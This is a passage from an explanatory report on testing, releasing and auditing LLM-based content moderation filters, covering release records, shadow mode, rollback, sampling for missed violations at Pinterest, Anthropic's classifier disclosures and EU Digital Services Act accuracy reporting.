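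They also suggest a formal condition for calling a prompt ready, such as beating a single non-expert reviewer by 5% on informedness (true positive rate minus false positive rate). None of the eight combinations of model and prompt in their comparison on adult content would have passed, because all had lower informedness than the reviewer. One prompt described as "balanced" had a false positive rate 57.2 percentage points higher than the reviewer's.

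### The release record

An outsider should be able to work out from the record what changed, why, and who agreed to it. For the forum, each release could have an entry like this:

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Policy version | The written policy in force, with its date |
| Prompt difference | Both full texts and a word-by-word comparison |
| Data | The labelled messages, where each came from, and the date and policy version of each label |
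| Search | The optimizer's version and instructions, and all 30 candidates, including the 29 it rejected |
| Model | The exact version, settings and any decision threshold |
| Results | Scores on the held-out test set, negative flips, jitter and block rates by topic |
| Approval | The approver's name, the date and each change of meaning that person accepted |
| Rollback point | The last good combination of prompt and model |

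An auditor can use the search and data entries to account for the winner's curse and for labels distorted by false reports. The Judge Card covers part of this list, but it describes a test, not a decision to release.

The filter should also store the release number with every verdict, so that when a member appeals, the reviewer can see which prompt blocked the message. An auditor can check the whole record by rerunning a release on its test messages and comparing the results with the original verdicts, which should match except for random variation between runs. The operator should save those original verdicts in case a provider withdraws the model.

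### Running the new version silently

Before using a new prompt to block messages, the team can run it on live traffic while the old prompt still determines which messages are blocked. Engineers call this shadow mode. It tests the new prompt on real messages instead of a test set, and the new prompt's mistakes harm nobody.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks the output of AI agents for fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, a rule against repeated boilerplate flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. If the checker had been blocking output, this false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers narrowed the rule the same day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This is good evidence against frequent false alarms but no evidence that the checker catches real faults.

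Anthropic ran a new jailbreak classifier silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The classifier, which has trained weights and no written prompt, flagged 0.05% of queries. Nearly all queries are presumably permitted, so its false positive rate on that traffic can't have been much above 0.05%, even if every flag was wrong.

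The paper compares this with 0.38% for a classifier in an earlier publication. But its comparison table lists 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for another of the new designs, so the improvement depends on the baseline. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many attacks got through. Anthropic relied on red-teamers for that, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

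A silent run requires extra model calls and can't show how people will respond to the new prompt, because users who write veiled threats won't change their wording until the filter starts to block them.

### Gradual release and rollback

The forum should then let the new prompt decide for a small share of members, perhaps 5%, and then for more. It should assign members rather than individual messages to each prompt. Otherwise, someone whose threat the new prompt blocked could keep posting it until it reached the old one.

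Gradual release limits the damage from a bad prompt but is a poor way to measure missed violations. If the forum receives a million messages a month, 5% of its traffic over a week comes to about 11,700 messages, of which about 12 are violations. With so few violations, even a large drop in TPR could go unnoticed.

The team should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, for example a doubling of the block rate on any permitted topic. Switching back takes seconds if the old prompt and model are still available. The team then has to run the old prompt on everything the new one blocked and restore any messages blocked by mistake. After a rollback, the classifier will again miss veiled threats that the new prompt was meant to catch, so moderators need to look for them by hand until a corrected version is ready.

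### What a log of blocked messages can't show

Operators who monitor only the log of blocked messages won't see the violations the filter missed, because those messages passed like any others. If the filter stopped recognizing veiled threats, the log would show only a drop in blocks, and the team might conclude that members were making fewer threats.

The log is ambiguous even about false positives. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, gives an example from Meta's public reports. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more innocent posts, but many people never appeal, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many such posts it removed. Davy concludes that counts of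 a system's own actions can't measure its accuracy unless people also judge whether those actions were right.

### Estimating a changed false positive rate

A random sample of all messages, taken before the filter acts, solves the problem for false positives. Suppose the forum released the prompt that had lowered the FPR on its test set from 5.0% to 4.3%. An election is now approaching, and the team wants to know whether the improvement has lasted. The team keeps running the old prompt without enforcing its decisions and draws 2,002 messages at random.

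At least one prompt flags 224 of the messages. Reviewers read those without knowing which prompt flagged them, and find two real violations. The team can treat the 1,778 messages that both prompts passed as permitted, since only about one passed message in 9,500 is a violation. That leaves 2,000 permitted messages:

| | New prompt flags | New prompt passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt flags | 80 | 36 | 116 |
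| Old prompt passes | 106 | 1,778 | 1,884 |
| Total | 186 | 1,814 | 2,000 |

The old prompt's FPR is 116/2,000, or 5.8%, and the new one's is 186/2,000, or 9.3%. As in McNemar's test, only the disagreements count:

difference = (106 − 36)/2,000 = 3.5 points

standard error = √(106 + 36 − (106 − 36)²/2,000)/2,000 = 0.59 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.3 to 4.7 points. At a million messages a month, the new prompt therefore wrongly blocks 23,000 to 47,000 more than the old one would.

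The same sample is almost useless for estimating TPR because it contains only two violations. A random sample of 10,000 messages that the filter passed would include about one missed violation. To find more, the forum has to sample some kinds of messages more heavily than others without biasing the result.

### How Pinterest samples for missed violations

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has done this daily at Pinterest for over a year. It measures prevalence, the share of all views on a given day that went to violating content:

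prevalence = views of violating posts / views of all posts

The system uses a language model with a written policy prompt only for measurement, and the model's labels never lead to the removal of a post.

Each day, the software samples posts. A post's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from another model. If two posts have 1,000 views each and risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is nine times as likely to be selected. To correct for this, the second counts nine times as much as the first if it is selected. The risk score therefore affects which posts the system examines without biasing the estimate. A small constant gives even posts with very low scores some chance of selection.

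This raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone, depending on the policy area. If the forum achieved a tenfold increase, its 10,000 passed messages would include about ten missed violations instead of one. Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise, because an occasional low-scoring violation then dominates it. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself.

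The language model labels the sample, and its mistakes can outweigh the sampling error. If it has a recall of r and an FPR of f, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of only 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Pinterest therefore optimizes its prompts for a low FPR, subject to a minimum recall. If it knows the recall and FPR, it can also calculate the true prevalence from the measured one.

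Several checks keep these errors in view:

- Before launch, the model and prompt have to meet a quality standard on a gold set labelled by policy specialists.
- Pinterest compares the model's prevalence estimates with the majority verdict of three human reviewers, and launches the measurement only if the bias is within a limit set for that policy.
- After launch, people check a random subsample of each day's items, drawn by the same weighted method.
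- Specialists periodically refresh the gold set, and the model has to pass again.
- A prompt or policy update needs the specialists' review and a passing gold-set score.

The human majority is an imperfect reference, but its F1 against the specialists' labels was about three points higher than a single reviewer's. The choice of model matters more. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points above a single reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below. If Pinterest switched from one model to the other without correcting for the difference in recall, the measured prevalence would change even if the actual prevalence hadn't.

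For its three example policies, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day and can typically detect relative weekly changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. When a change is large enough, the system alerts an engineer. Staff first relabel the same items and have specialists check the most influential ones, because the labeller may have caused a sudden rise. Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels and the model's quality on each policy confidential, so outsiders can't check the results.

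Prevalence alone can't show whether a filter has become worse, because prevalence also rises when people post more violations. A forum comparing two prompts should sample messages before filtering, weight them by risk, and run both prompts on the violations it finds.

### Separating the causes of a change

When quality falls after a release, the cause may be new content or a technical fault. To tell which, Tian and colleagues test the current model and prompt twice. The first test uses the newest gold-set items and shows whether the model and prompt handle new content. The second uses the old version of the gold set, which produced their original score. Nothing in this test should have changed, so a lower score points to a software fault or an unannounced change in the model.

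Automatic alarms can monitor a classifier between these checks. Leong (2026) tested alarms that compare recent data with earlier data in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. On mixed production traffic, one common statistical test raised 5.4 times as many false alarms until Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a different signal, which estimates without new labels whether each verdict is correct under the operator's written policy. A team can use either alarm to decide when to draw a fresh sample, but people still have to label that sample.

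### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes a recent rule revision. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and expected many false positives. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, and Anthropic calls this a fallback. Over several weeks, staff consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its written list of rules. They then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing.

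According to the announcement, questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly pass, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. The announcement doesn't include the old or new rules. Its 85% figure is a drop in flags, so readers can't work out the false positive rate before or after the change. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a miss rate. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser rule.

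Outsiders can measure some of this if blocks are visible. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had kept some other safeguards invisible, saying this let it target them more narrowly and launch quickly with few false positives. In June it made their fallbacks visible too and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

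### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very small companies are exempt, and the forum might be one of them. The largest platforms must report every six months and break the figures down by official EU language.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, objected that the Act didn't define accuracy or specify the data for measuring it. They added that accuracy in its literal sense, the share of correct verdicts, is unsuitable when violations are rare.

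The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the duty more specific. Its templates include accuracy, precision and recall for each classifier, and a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of views. But they specify the first three "for automatically removed content". Precision can be calculated from removed content alone, but recall also depends on the violations the classifier failed to remove.

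The first reports under these templates cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight platforms. If a platform's three figures come from the same items, they also determine what share of those items was violating:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision)/precision)

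The last column below applies this formula to five of the platforms:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Below about 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |

A classifier that flagged nothing would match YouTube's high accuracy on those items. TikTok's and X's figures seem to come from collections made up mostly of violations, so their high recall may be little evidence of how the classifiers perform on live traffic. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items. The platforms may have averaged over several classifiers or countries, in which case the formula doesn't apply and the figures aren't comparable.

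Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

Davy, writing about the DSA's main reporting duties, calls the accuracy information published so far essentially meaningless. The new templates at least make platforms name precision and recall, which exposes oddities in the figures, but checking the figures requires access to the underlying data. Zornetta (2026) considers the independent audits required by Article 37 one of the DSA's most significant responses to platform disclosures that nobody can verify.

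### Where reporting stops short of rule changes

None of these duties requires an operator to publish a changed rule. In the Commission's template, platforms report "substantive changes" that alter how they calculate their figures or that would have changed earlier figures. A rewritten classifier prompt might qualify, but the template has no requirement to include the old and new wording, the date of the change or the topics affected. The explanation and a summary of the platform's own-initiative moderation must also fit in a single field of at most 5,000 characters.

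Half-yearly figures can also hide a short-lived mistake. If the forum's false positive rate was 9.3% for nine days and 5.0% for the other 175, the average would be 5.2%.

The EU's public database of individual moderation decisions is more detailed. The eight platforms submitted 630 million entries for the second half of 2025. But the database records only actions taken, so it omits missed violations. Earlier studies cited by Trujillo and colleagues also found that platforms mostly gave a breach of their terms of service as the reason, without naming the provision. Entries for similar posts would therefore look the same under a platform's old rule and its new one.

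Publishing a short notice whenever a rewrite changes the rule's meaning would fill much of this gap without exposing the prompt to attackers. For example, the forum could write, "From 4 May, we also remove posts that say where a private person works. In a trial, this affected 2 posts in every 1,000."
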